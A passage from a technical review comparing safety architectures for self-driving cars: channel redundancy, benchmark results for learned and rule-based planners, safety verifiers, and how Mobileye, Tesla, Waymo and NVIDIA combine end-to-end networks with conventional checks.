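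Learned subsystems may also share errors from training. According to the 2024 slides, Mobileye's automatic labelling relies on powerful sensors and knowledge of what happened next. A large offline network then trains smaller ones for different products. If the labelling software missed fallen motorcyclists, camera and radar networks trained on its labels might both miss them too. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a comparison of designs with several channels, warns of a related risk: when engineers develop the normal and safety perception systems together, an error that appears in both at once goes undetected. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) tries to limit this risk by adding a perception path without AI to a group of learned models that check one another.

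A shared map or computer can also make both channels fail together. Shashua told Cutress that Mobileye's maps are "part of the perception". If roadworks have moved a lane and the map is out of date, both channels might place a stopped car in the wrong lane. The chip Mobileye announced in 2022 put the whole driving system on one piece of silicon. The company split the chip's processing cores into two groups and planned a separate small chip that could bring the car to a safe stop.

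John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) reports the best-known experiment on independent development, which used ordinary software. They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But different programmers had trouble with the same difficult inputs, and in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed on the same test case, far more often than independence would predict.

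A camera and a radar differ much more than two programs that receive identical data, so the experiment does not show that Mobileye's channels fail together at a similar rate. It applies more directly to the software that interprets the sensor data. A pedestrian in an unusual posture, partly hidden by a van, could be difficult for both channels even if different teams wrote the code.

### What Mobileye has measured

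Independence is very hard to establish from driving data. Suppose the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel each fail once in 7,000 hours. A million hours of recordings would then contain about 140 camera failures. Even if the radar-lidar channel worked correctly during all of them, engineers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails in less than about 2 percent of such cases. If the two channels were independent, it would fail in one in 7,000. Confirming a rate that low would require about 21,000 camera failures, and therefore about 150 million hours of driving, which is as much as testing the complete system directly would require.

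The saving in data therefore depends on having other reasons to believe that the subsystems fail independently. Werling and colleagues give an example of 1,000 pedestrian encounters in which three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Assuming independence, they estimate that a two-out-of-three vote would miss about one pedestrian in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100 times as many encounters. They treat independence as a first approximation, then model influences such as rain and the position of the obstacle. Modelling these influences is better than assuming that c is small, but it cannot account for a common cause that nobody has thought of.

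Mobileye has published much less evidence that the two channels fail independently. The 2017 paper assumes approximate independence and argues for it from sensor physics. The theorem in the 2024 slides assumes independence outright, and one of Mobileye's web pages states that the chance of missing an object is the product of the two channels' chances. Intel's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite* says the combined system is "believed" to deliver its benefit. None of these statements is a measurement of how often the channels fail together.

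In 2020 Mobileye released an unedited 40-minute film of a car driving through Jerusalem with 12 cameras and no radar or lidar. Shashua told Cutress that the company also had cars driving on radar and lidar alone, with a safety driver. These drives show that each channel can support a complete driving system, but a 40-minute film provides almost no evidence about a failure that should occur once in 7,000 hours.

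Mobileye's safety target has also changed. In 2020 Shashua called a thousandfold improvement over human drivers a "must". *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires only that the overall mean time between failures be at least as good as human statistics, and separately requires eliminating unreasonable risk. By Shashua's figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours, any car, even one driven by a single network, could be shown to meet the first requirement by driving 150,000 hours without such a crash. The stronger reason for redundancy is now that one subsystem's mistake should not be enough to cause a crash.

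### Cameras alone and end-to-end channels

Tesla, by contrast, began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that when radar and cameras disagree, the car should trust the cameras because they are more precise. He has since claimed that disagreements between sensors make a car less safe. Supporters of Tesla's approach add that cameras are cheap and that people drive mainly by sight.

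Musk's concern is justified when the additional subsystems are poor. Suppose the camera subsystem fails once in 100,000 hours and the other two fail independently once in 100 hours. The weaker two will be wrong together about once in 10,000 hours and outvote the camera, so the car will fail about ten times as often as it would with the camera alone. Shashua told Cutress that the radars of the time could not reliably separate a pedestrian from a nearby vehicle or detect a vehicle under a bridge. Mobileye was developing a higher-resolution radar for this reason. If the additional subsystems are good, disagreement between them reveals errors that might go undetected in a car with one type of sensor.

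A camera-only car can still have some redundancy. Within its camera channel, Mobileye detects vehicles in several ways, which include recognising their appearance, combining the camera images into a view from above, labelling every pixel, and reconstructing the scene as a three-dimensional cloud of points. If one algorithm makes a mistake, another can catch it, but low sun that blinds the camera affects them all. Shashua told Cutress that Mobileye's camera-only system was not robust enough to drive without human supervision.

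Mobileye also objects to feeding all the sensors into one end-to-end network. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz explain why with a theorem, which assumes that radar, lidar and camera each give the wrong answer with probability ε, but that the camera's answer is much harder to learn to read. Training the three separately and taking a majority vote reduces the error to the order of ε². A single network quickly learns to use radar and lidar, which leaves few examples in which the camera would improve its answer. Its error therefore stays at about ε for roughly 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn the camera task alone, or 1,000 times as long if ε is one in 1,000.

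The example is artificial, and it assumes that the sensors fail independently. Engineers could avoid the problem by training the camera part first, or by hiding the radar and lidar data in some training examples. The example is a reasonable warning to companies that combine several sensors in one network, but it does not apply to Tesla's cameras-only approach, which has no easier sensor for the network to learn from instead.

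An end-to-end network can be one of the redundant subsystems, as in Mobileye's system. If an end-to-end primary fails once in 1,000 hours, the guardian and fallback each fail once in 100,000, and all three fail independently, the complete system fails about once in 50 million hours. Most of that reliability comes from the guardian and fallback. In Mobileye's design, however, the end-to-end branch shares layers with the branch that produces the sensing state. If those layers miss a pedestrian, both outputs can be wrong. An end-to-end network with its own sensors and training data would be a more independent primary but would cost more to build and run.

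## Benchmark experiments with learned planners, rule-based planners and combinations

The failure rates in these redundancy calculations are assumptions. Benchmarks cover too little driving to measure the real rates, but they let researchers test different planners on the same scenes, or replace one part of a system while keeping the rest fixed.

### The 2023 nuPlan result

The nuPlan benchmark contains 1,300 hours of recorded city driving, according to *CarPLAN* (2026). Researchers often test planners on Val14, a selection of 1,118 short scenes from these recordings. The planner controls one car and receives the positions of other road users directly, so nuPlan tests planning without perception. The other road users either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car. When they react, the intelligent driver model sets each vehicle's speed. A planner can score up to 100 points per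 scene for progress, comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping a safe time to collision. A collision that is the planner's fault reduces the scene's score to zero.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a planner with no learned parts. It follows the centre of the lane and considers 15 candidate paths, which combine five target speeds with three sideways positions a metre apart. It simulates each candidate, assuming that other road users will keep their current speed and direction, and picks the one with the best mix of rule compliance, progress and comfort. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists PDM-Closed's scores as 92.8 with replayed traffic and 92.1 with reactive traffic. PDM-Open, a learned planner from the 2023 paper, scores about 54 in both.

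Yet PDM-Closed does very badly in open-loop tests, which reward a planner for matching the recorded human path. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed how little such tests can measure. On nuScenes, a dataset many end-to-end researchers use, a network can match the best planners using only the car's own motion, with no view of the road. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, gives the average error of such a network as 0.35 metres, against 0.66 for UniAD. But *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that a similar network, AD-MLP, has a success rate of zero on the closed-loop Bench2Drive benchmark.

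### Self-play and the current nuPlan scores

By 2025 a learned planner had outperformed PDM-Closed. GIGAFLOW, from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), learned by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself, without training on nuPlan's recordings. As the planner improved, so did the traffic, which made the training harder without anyone having to design harder scenarios.

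The table combines scores from Look and from Le Large and colleagues. Test14-hard is a smaller set of scenes that researchers chose because PDM-Closed performs badly on them.

| Planner | Method | Val14, replayed | Val14, reactive | Test14-hard, replayed | Test14-hard, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
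| FlowDrive | Imitation | 91.2 | 85.4 | – | – |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 | – | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | – | 93.8 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Imitation and rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| Mosaic | Imitation and rules | 95.6 | 94.2 | – | – |

On Val14 with reactive traffic, GIGAFLOW scores 1.7 points higher than the 2023 rule-based planner. Planners trained only by imitation score 7 to 9 points lower than that planner, but they come close to it when the traffic replays its recorded movements. Planners that combine learning with rules score highest, though one of them, Mosaic, leads GIGAFLOW by only 0.4 points.

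*DriveMLP* (2026) suggests that the imitation planners' losses may come from learning correlations between other cars' movements and the right action that hold only while those cars follow their recordings. The reactive test may also favor PDM-Closed, because that planner generates its candidate paths with the same intelligent driver model that controls the surrounding traffic.

Scores fall sharply in rarer situations. On interPlan, an extension of nuPlan with jaywalkers, crashed cars and construction zones, PDM-Closed scores 41 and Mosaic 54. *GRID-Planner* (2026) reports 57 for a purely learned planner. However, it also reports 53 for Diffusion Planner, for which Le Large and colleagues report 25. This large discrepancy makes it unsafe to compare interPlan scores from different papers.

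*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) quotes GIGAFLOW's best-known result, more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. At 50 km/h this is about 60,000 hours, far more than in the other experiments here but less than a hundredth of the 10 million hours Mobileye aims for with carmakers. The result also comes from traffic in which every driver had learned the same policy, much like the "utopia" in which RSS guarantees that nobody collides.

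Real traffic differs from simulation, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that planners trained by self-play can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GIGAFLOW trained only on synthetic maps, and *Pictura* (2026) that it relies on information about its surroundings that a car's sensors can hardly provide. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach with open-source software, for eventual use in the Estonian city of Tartu, but the resulting planners did not reach the same performance. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a simulator meant to bring training closer to real sensor input by giving the planner simple rendered images instead of exact positions.

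### Planners that work from camera images

NAVSIM tests end-to-end planners on recorded camera images. The planner outputs a path for the next four seconds, and a simulator scores it assuming that other road users do not react to the car. A harder version, navhard, adds rendered views of places a path might lead to and scores the planner's decisions there as well.

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar et al., 2026) collects the published navhard scores. The best camera-based learned planner scores 56.3, nearly matching PDM-Closed at 56.6, even though PDM-Closed had the considerable advantage of knowing the true positions of all road users. Published scores on navtest, the ordinary version, reach about 91, but older and newer scores are hard to compare because a correction to the scoring software in September 2025 raised results by 2 to 7 points.

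Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop and runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one hazard. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that the driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. A car that finishes the route but hits a vehicle (a penalty of 0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The success rate counts only routes that the car completes without an infraction.

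*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* reports a driving score of 87.0 and a success rate of 72 percent for its version of TF++, an end-to-end network. The vision-language-action models listed in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) succeed on 40 to 58 percent of routes. PDM-Lite, the rule-based program that produced TF++'s training examples, has a driving score of 97.0, but it reads the true state of the simulation. A 72 percent success rate means about 62 failed routes in 33 kilometres of driving, but the benchmark has a hazard every 150 metres, far more often than a real car meets one.

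Longer routes are harder for planners. On Longest6 v2, another CARLA benchmark, every earlier planner in *CLEAR*'s (2026) comparison failed every route. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation learning improved the results substantially. *CLEAR* also claims the highest score in its own Bench2Drive comparison.

### The same perception with a different planner

These comparisons change perception and planning together, so they can't show which of the two causes a crash. In November 2026, Look separated them by keeping UniAD's trained perception unchanged and replacing only its learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners in turn. The planners received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, but no detailed map. He tested them in HUGSIM, which reconstructs photorealistic scenes from real drives and inserts other cars.

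Nine of the 16 planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best, a textbook planner, raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It searches for a path that the car can physically drive around stationary obstacles, then optimises the path and speed using the forecast positions of moving cars. In 80 scenes with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit it 31 times and the textbook planner 13 times. The textbook planner brought no improvement when other cars deliberately steered into the tested car.

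All 16 planners had fewer collisions per step driven than UniAD's own planner, but only the two best also completed more of the route. The rest were safer partly because they drove slowly and did not get far.

UniAD's planner crashed into a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner finished the route using the same perception, so the sensing state contained enough information to avoid the crash in at least those runs. This counts against the argument that an explicit interface discards information the planner needs, since UniAD's own planner could use the learned features behind the object list and still did worse. However, the experiment does not show that textbook planners beat learned ones in general. UniAD dates from 2023 and its planner learned by imitation, and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scores 44.9 on the same scenes.

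### Rules that choose or reject a path

Adding rules to a learned planner consistently improves its nuPlan scores. Refining Diffusion Planner's paths with rules raises its Val14 score by about 4 points with replayed traffic and 10 with reactive traffic. *MISTY* (2026) describes a typical method, in which the network proposes many paths and a formula selects one based on progress, safety and comfort. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out that such additions make it hard to tell how good the learned planner itself is.

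Le Large and colleagues measured the effect of a safety check separately. Their system, Mosaic, runs PDM-Closed alongside an extended version of FlowDrive. At every step, a verifier rejects any path that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds if all other road users kept their current speed and direction. The system then uses a formula to choose between the remaining paths. If both planners fail the check, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

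| System on Val14, reactive traffic | At-fault collisions in 1,118 scenes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 | 92.8 |
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 92.2 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared verifier | 17 | 92.4 |
| Extended FlowDrive with its original check | 25 | 93.0 |
| Extended FlowDrive with the shared verifier | 15 | 93.4 |
| Both planners with the verifier | 16 | 94.2 |

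The verifier reduced collisions by 60 percent, and the overall score, which includes progress, went up. Emergency braking took over in only 0.12 percent of time steps, because when one planner's path failed the check, the other's usually passed. Running two planners let the car choose the better path in each situation but did not prevent further collisions. On interPlan, each planner alone scored zero in scenes with crashed cars, while the combination scored 30.

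This experiment is the clearest evidence for a safety layer, but its verifier is much more permissive than RSS. If one car follows 10 metres behind another, both at 50 km/h, the verifier accepts the gap because it is not closing, whereas RSS with Intel's defaults would require 41 metres. The experiment therefore supports checking a planner's output, but it does not support using the RSS distances to do so.

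Experiments with RSS distances have mostly used hand-written planners. In *eRSS-RAMP*, Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) built the distances into a planner as constraints on the shape and timing of a lane change. In their simulations, the car merged in 73.5 percent less time and over a 53 percent shorter distance than with other methods, and the planner also found collision-free paths in emergencies. This suggests that RSS need not slow a car down if the planner accounts for the distances from the start. However, if no large enough gap opens, as would often happen in dense highway traffic, the car must stop at the end of its lane. A learned planner trained without these constraints might propose many paths that violate them.

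### Facts as inputs and facts as a check

Jain and colleagues froze Drive-JEPA, a camera-based planner, and trained a separate vision-language model to supply the distances and speeds that a safety layer needs. The model writes a fact sheet for each scene that lists the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the car ahead, the positions and speeds of nearby road users, and how far the car can drive before it has to stop.

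The researchers first gave the facts to learned components as additional inputs. The component that ranks the planner's candidate paths changed its choice in more than a third of frames when they removed the facts, but the facts did not improve its driving. It scored 35.5 on navhard with the facts and 36.7 without them. A retrained version of the planner's output layer scored 39.4 with the facts and 40.8 without. Neither difference is statistically clear, and both components performed worse than the original planner, which scored 41.2, so a better-designed component might still benefit from the facts.

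The researchers then used hand-written rules to remove any path that contradicted the fact sheet, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light or passing within half a metre of a listed road user. This raised the score from 41.2 to 43.6. Switching to the next-best path in the same frames without consulting the facts raised it by only about 0.4 points. The facts therefore contributed an estimated 2.0 points, but the 95 percent interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2, so the researchers could not rule out that the facts made no difference.

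With exact facts from maps and annotations, the score rose to 45.6 and the facts' contribution rose to 3.6 points, with an interval clearly above zero. The quality of the sensing state therefore probably limits such a check. The vision-language model missed about a third of red lights in real images, and the simulator confirmed the stated reason for only 40 percent of the check's interventions. However, further training reduced the gain from 2.4 to 1.2 points, even though it made the fact sheets more accurate on average.

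Most of the improvement came from other changes. Jain and colleagues trained a path scorer to predict the simulator's scores for each candidate path on collisions, traffic lights, progress and comfort. They also added a "plan memory" that keeps successive plans consistent. In the end, they used the fact sheet only to limit how far the car may travel.

| System | Serious failures on navhard, real / rendered frames | navhard score | Progress on navtest | navtest score |
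|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen planner | 8.7% / 28.6% | 41.2 | 92.1 | 87.9 |
| With path scorer | 5.6% / 18.0% | 50.7 | 90.0 | 88.1 |
| With plan memory as well | 5.8% / 18.1% | 51.8 | 87.4 | 90.2 |
| With distance limit as well | 5.1% / 16.9% | 52.2 | 84.7 | 88.2 |

(A serious failure is a collision, leaving the road, driving against traffic or running a red light.)

The path scorer learned from the simulator's hand-written safety checks, so rules can be useful during training even if none run in the car. The distance limit prevented a few more failures but made the car less likely to move. It raised the score by 3.7 points in the 344 navtest scenes where the original planner failed and lowered it by 2.1 points in the rest. The average fell because the original planner already handled about 97 percent of all the scenes.

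A driving model's own explanation could also serve as a check. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of written reasoning and planned paths from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. They judged a third of the explanations unreliable, usually because they described something that was not in the scene. Of the 100 paths with reliable explanations, 26 did not match the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74.

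A perfect detector of mismatches would therefore catch seven of the nine unsafe paths but also interrupt 19 safe ones. The automatic monitors that Yu and colleagues built were less accurate and often raised false alarms. The researchers tested only detection, and the effect on collisions and progress would also depend on what the car did after an alarm.

### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a network has some property for a whole range of inputs, whereas a safety layer treats the network as a black box. A common method passes the input range through each layer of the network and calculates limits on the output. These limits are often wider than the true output range, and the excess grows with network size and the number of time steps.

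In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) estimate that verification tools can handle a few hundred neurons when the network controls a moving system, while modern planners often have millions. They therefore verify a separate controller with at most about 100 neurons, which follows a fixed path from the large planner. If the proof succeeds, they store the path in a library for later use. They tested this on small robots and simulated quadcopters. The method can guarantee that a robot follows a path without leaving a known safe area, but on a road the safe area changes whenever another road user moves.

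Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, verified larger networks by asking a narrower question. Their four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons and steer a simulated car at a constant 20 mph, with no other traffic. For each position on a route, they took a clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

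The verifier then has only one unknown, s, instead of thousands of pixels. It calculates how far the steering could deviate at any strength of fog, averaged over the route. The tolerance is strict because a steering error of about 0.8 degrees, held for 1.85 seconds, would move the car 67 centimetres, to the edge of its lane.

Excluding the clear-weather cases, where there is nothing to verify, the verifier's results agreed with simulated drives in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, it did not certify the network although the car stayed in its lane, so it never certified a network that failed. The agreement on one of the two roads is less impressive because the researchers chose the value of 1.85 seconds from failures on that road.

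One of the matches on the other road is also doubtful. The car left its lane in full fog, where the calculated error was only 69 percent of the tolerance. The verifier did not certify the network because the calculated error reached 101 percent of the tolerance at a lower fog strength. The rejection was correct, but the calculation does not explain the failure in full fog.

This work shows that engineers can prove limited facts about a small camera-to-steering network. Proving that the car will not hit a pedestrian would still require a formal definition of which images contain one.

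### What simulation leaves out

In reactive nuPlan tests, the intelligent driver model controls the speed of other vehicles within their lanes but does not make them cut in, so the tests cannot show whether the long gaps that RSS requires would lead other drivers to cut in. Recorded human driving also scores lower in these tests. According to Le Large and colleagues, the recorded human paths score 93.5 on Val14 when the other traffic replays its recorded movements but only 80.3 when it reacts, because the recorded driver cannot respond to changes. A higher score for Mosaic than for the human recordings therefore does not mean that Mosaic drives better than people.

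Val14 contains almost no rare events. Each scene lasts about 15 seconds, so the set contains less than five hours of driving. Zero collisions over the full set would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that a planner averages more than about an hour and a half between collisions in such scenes. Planners also have little room left to improve on Val14. Le Large and colleagues examined Mosaic's 16 remaining collisions and found that no planner could have avoided ten of them, because the scene began too late or contained objects that did not exist. They attribute two more to errors in assigning fault.

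The benchmarks calculate their scores with hand-written rules. PDM-Closed chooses its path with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's scoring formula, and NAVSIM's "predictive driver model score" shares the planner's name. Any planner that optimises a benchmark's formula has an advantage on it, and learned planners can do this too. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised a planner's nuPlan score but also produced higher peaks of jerk. However, the similarity between formulas explains only a small part of PDM-Closed's success, because one of Look's textbook planners uses its own formula and scores within 3 points of PDM-Closed on Val14.

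A benchmark can penalize good judgement that its scoring rules don't account for. A planner that steered around a large puddle through an empty oncoming lane, as in Elluswamy's example, could lose points on nuPlan for driving against the direction of traffic.

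## Which components end-to-end driving replaced in the companies' systems

Outsiders learn which components companies have replaced in cars on the road mostly from the companies' own engineering posts, talks, product pages and interviews. These descriptions are reasonable evidence that a component exists but weak evidence of how well it works. They indicate that learned planners now do most of the driving at Tesla, Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA. The systems differ in what else runs in the car, and the companies that disclose the most have kept much of the older structure.

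### Tesla, Wayve and comma.ai

Tesla used neural networks for perception long before it adopted end-to-end driving. At its AI Day in 2022, the company described a planner that searched through candidate paths. Neural networks proposed and scored some of them, and explicit code checked them for collisions and comfort. Version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached most customers in early 2024, replaced this planner with an end-to-end neural network on city streets. According to Tesla's release notes, the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. Highway driving moved to the new network later that year. Versions 13 and 14 added sound as an input.

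The switch therefore removed a planner that was already partly learned and the interface that fed it. That interface was one of Elluswamy's stated reasons for the switch. In a post that qwagrox quotes in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he calls the boundary between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". He concedes that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first.

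Tesla can still produce something like a sensing state, the three-dimensional reconstruction that Elluswamy has described. Teslarati reports that the reconstruction uses a form of Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft-edged blobs. But it is unclear from Elluswamy's descriptions whether the driving path depends on the reconstruction, or whether a separate program compares the path with it while the car drives.

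In a supervised car, the driver is a safety layer. Elluswamy said in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were running without a safety driver, so any remaining check has to be in the software or outside the car. The largest gap in Tesla's public account is what any such check consists of.

Wayve had no hand-written planner to replace. According to Sequoia Capital, Kendall chose end-to-end learning when he started the company in 2017, while most competitors were writing large C++ programs with code for cases such as double-parked cars. In his interview with the investment firm, he says he wants a separate safety case but does not describe a component that checks the network's output. The interview is thin evidence about a production system, and Wayve may still have such a component.

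*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), from comma.ai, gives the clearest account of driving without hand-written rules. It describes training a planner in two kinds of simulator. One shifts recorded images to show the road from positions the car never occupied, and the other is a learned world model. In both, the planner can practise recovering from its own mistakes. The company deployed the planner in a driver-assistance system that requires a person to watch the road. The deployment is good evidence that such a planner can drive a real car, but it does not show that the planner can do so without any outside check.

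### Waymo's foundation model and validation layer

Waymo began with many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for recognising when a light turns green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo moved to fewer, larger models so that data, rather than "brittle human priors", would determine what is relevant. This reasoning is close to Sutton's argument, although Mobileye's slides group Waymo with Mobileye.

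Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes EMMA, a research model that was an intermediate step. EMMA turned camera data directly into paths, objects and road elements, but its spatial reasoning was poor and it needed too much computing power for a car. Waymo's commercial cars now use a different foundation model, which engineers also train end to end.

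According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model's sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. A second, slower component, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane beside it is free, for example, this component can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Both components feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, map information and signals for checking the path.

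These components pass each other both embeddings and a sensing state, which is an explicit list of objects, their attributes and the elements of the road. Embeddings are lists of numbers without assigned meanings. They can carry details that nobody defined in advance, so Waymo avoids much of the information loss of a modular stack.

Waymo says it keeps a structured representation because this allows a safety check while the car drives, makes large simulations more efficient, and provides verifiable feedback for evaluation and reinforcement learning. All three uses require facts that a program can test, which embeddings do not supply.

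A modular stack first predicts what other road users will do, then plans the car's actions. In the diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), the same decoder outputs the predictions and the car's own actions in parallel. This should make it easier to represent how each affects the other, for instance when a driver slows down because the Waymo car has started to merge.

The foundation model is too large to run in a car. Engineers train large "teacher" models for driving, simulation and evaluation, then train smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour. The student models in the car have the same general structure as the foundation model.

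In Waymo's system, a separate validation layer checks the generative model's paths before the car follows them. Waymo described this layer in 2025. In 2026 it added that the layer tests every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this arrangement non-negotiable for Level 4 driving at scale.

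However, the layer is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, whereas an RSS check applies a fixed formula. A learned component might only supply estimates to fixed rules, or it might itself judge whether a path is acceptable. In the second case, the limit is enforced only if that judgement is correct, and a proof about the limit would not show that it is. Waymo's two posts do not make clear which is the case. They also give no numerical limits or rejection rate, and do not describe what the car does after rejecting a path.

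It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. Some of its input comes from the world decoder, which also generates the path. If the sensor fusion encoder misses a pedestrian, the decoder may propose driving on, and the validation layer may have no pedestrian to check the path against. A second perception system would solve this, but Waymo has not described one for the validation layer. This omission is important because even if the two components share only a small fraction of their failures, those shared failures can account for most failures of the combined system.

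Waymo's evaluation has a related weakness, because the planner, the simulator and the "Critic" all derive from the same foundation model. The Critic searches driving logs for unsafe, unlawful or uncomfortable behaviour, and is meant to keep the planner from evaluating itself. Because a log contains what happened next, the Critic should catch many errors that the planner could not have recognised at the time, but both could still miss a type of object that the foundation model handles badly.

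Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, as saying that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at the company's scale. The statement deserves some weight because Waymo has tried such systems and can compare them with its years of driverless operation. But it came without test results, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour Waymo because of its head start. Thirumalai's finding is about the end-to-end systems Waymo built, and Tesla's might be better or worse.

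### NVIDIA's two stacks in Mercedes cars

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which Mercedes-Benz uses in the new CLA, instead contains two complete driving systems. NVIDIA says an end-to-end stack does the core driving while a "classical" safety stack runs in parallel. According to the company's product page, the end-to-end stack runs Alpamayo, the vision-language-action model, and the classical stack has its own safety-certified perception and planning.

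A diagram in an NVIDIA (2025) product brief shows a modular stack, with perception, prediction and planning, beside an end-to-end foundation model. Other labels include "anomalies and uncertainty" and "safety guardrails", and the controller receives either a "validated" end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. The diagram seems to show that the end-to-end model proposes a path, the guardrails check it using the modular stack's view of the road, and the car follows the modular stack's path if the proposal fails.

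On that reading, each stack would make up for the other's misses at the van. If the end-to-end model misses the pedestrian but the conventional perception detects her, the guardrails reject the plan and the car follows the fallback. If the conventional perception misses her but the end-to-end model slows the car down, the guardrails don't reject the plan. The car would normally drive on at full speed only if both missed her.

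False detections are harder to handle. If the conventional perception detects a pedestrian who is not there, the guardrails may reject a good plan, and the fallback may brake for the same imaginary person. Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback rule avoids this only if the guardian and the fallback make independent errors. In NVIDIA's design, the guardrails and the fallback may share a perception system. A blinded camera could also affect both stacks, although NVIDIA says the vehicle architecture includes different kinds of sensors and redundant hardware.

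Little is public about how the car makes the choice. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" as a separate part of the stack. The name suggests that this part makes the choice, but the report gives no thresholds or test results. Tech Newsday's *Nvidia demonstrates hands-free driving system in Mercedes test ride* describes the conventional stack as checking that the car follows the rules of the road.

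Turing Post uses "Halos" to mean the conventional safety stack, but NVIDIA also uses the name for a whole programme of certified chips, operating systems, simulation and inspection. A car that "has Halos" therefore may not have a rule-based planner that can overrule the learned one.

In June 2026 NVIDIA described its guardrails more specifically as deterministic, rule-based functions "designed to behave within defined bounds". Its examples include automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and blind spot monitoring. These are much narrower than RSS, since emergency braking generally does not react to a short but steady gap to the car ahead. If the production guardrails consist mainly of such functions, NVIDIA has kept hand-written protection against imminent crashes but lets the learned planner largely choose the following distance.

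In NVIDIA's announcement of Halos, Marco Pavone, who leads the company's research on automated vehicles, said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", in which engineers verify components one by one and then combine the results. A conventional stack can still be verified this way, which is a good reason to keep one as a second stack. But the developer then has to build and maintain a second system, which Kendall objects to. Huang said the whole project with Mercedes took several thousand people and at least five years, but he didn't give separate figures for the second stack.

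The CLA is a supervised Level 2++ car, so its driver provides a further check. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* (Soares) describes a planned Level 4 version of the design for robotaxis, which would also run both stacks in parallel. That version would have no driver to correct a wrong choice between the two plans.

### What happened to RSS and the Safety Force Field

RSS had early support outside Mobileye. In 2018 the Chinese internet company Baidu announced that it would integrate the model into Apollo, its open platform for automated driving. The following year, a Chinese industry alliance approved a technical standard based on RSS. Baidu's announcement does not show that the formulas limit what its robotaxis do today, and a company can use the definitions for testing without putting them in the car.

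In 2019, NVIDIA introduced the Safety Force Field, a rival formal safety model that has a lot in common with RSS. Verdict reported that Huang called it a "safety cocoon" and that the company compared its effect to magnets repelling each other. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* presents it as a mathematically proven layer that can work with any driving software. In *DRIVE Labs*, Ng describes it as an independent supervisor that checks the commands of the main planner, human or program, in real time and can "veto and correct" them.

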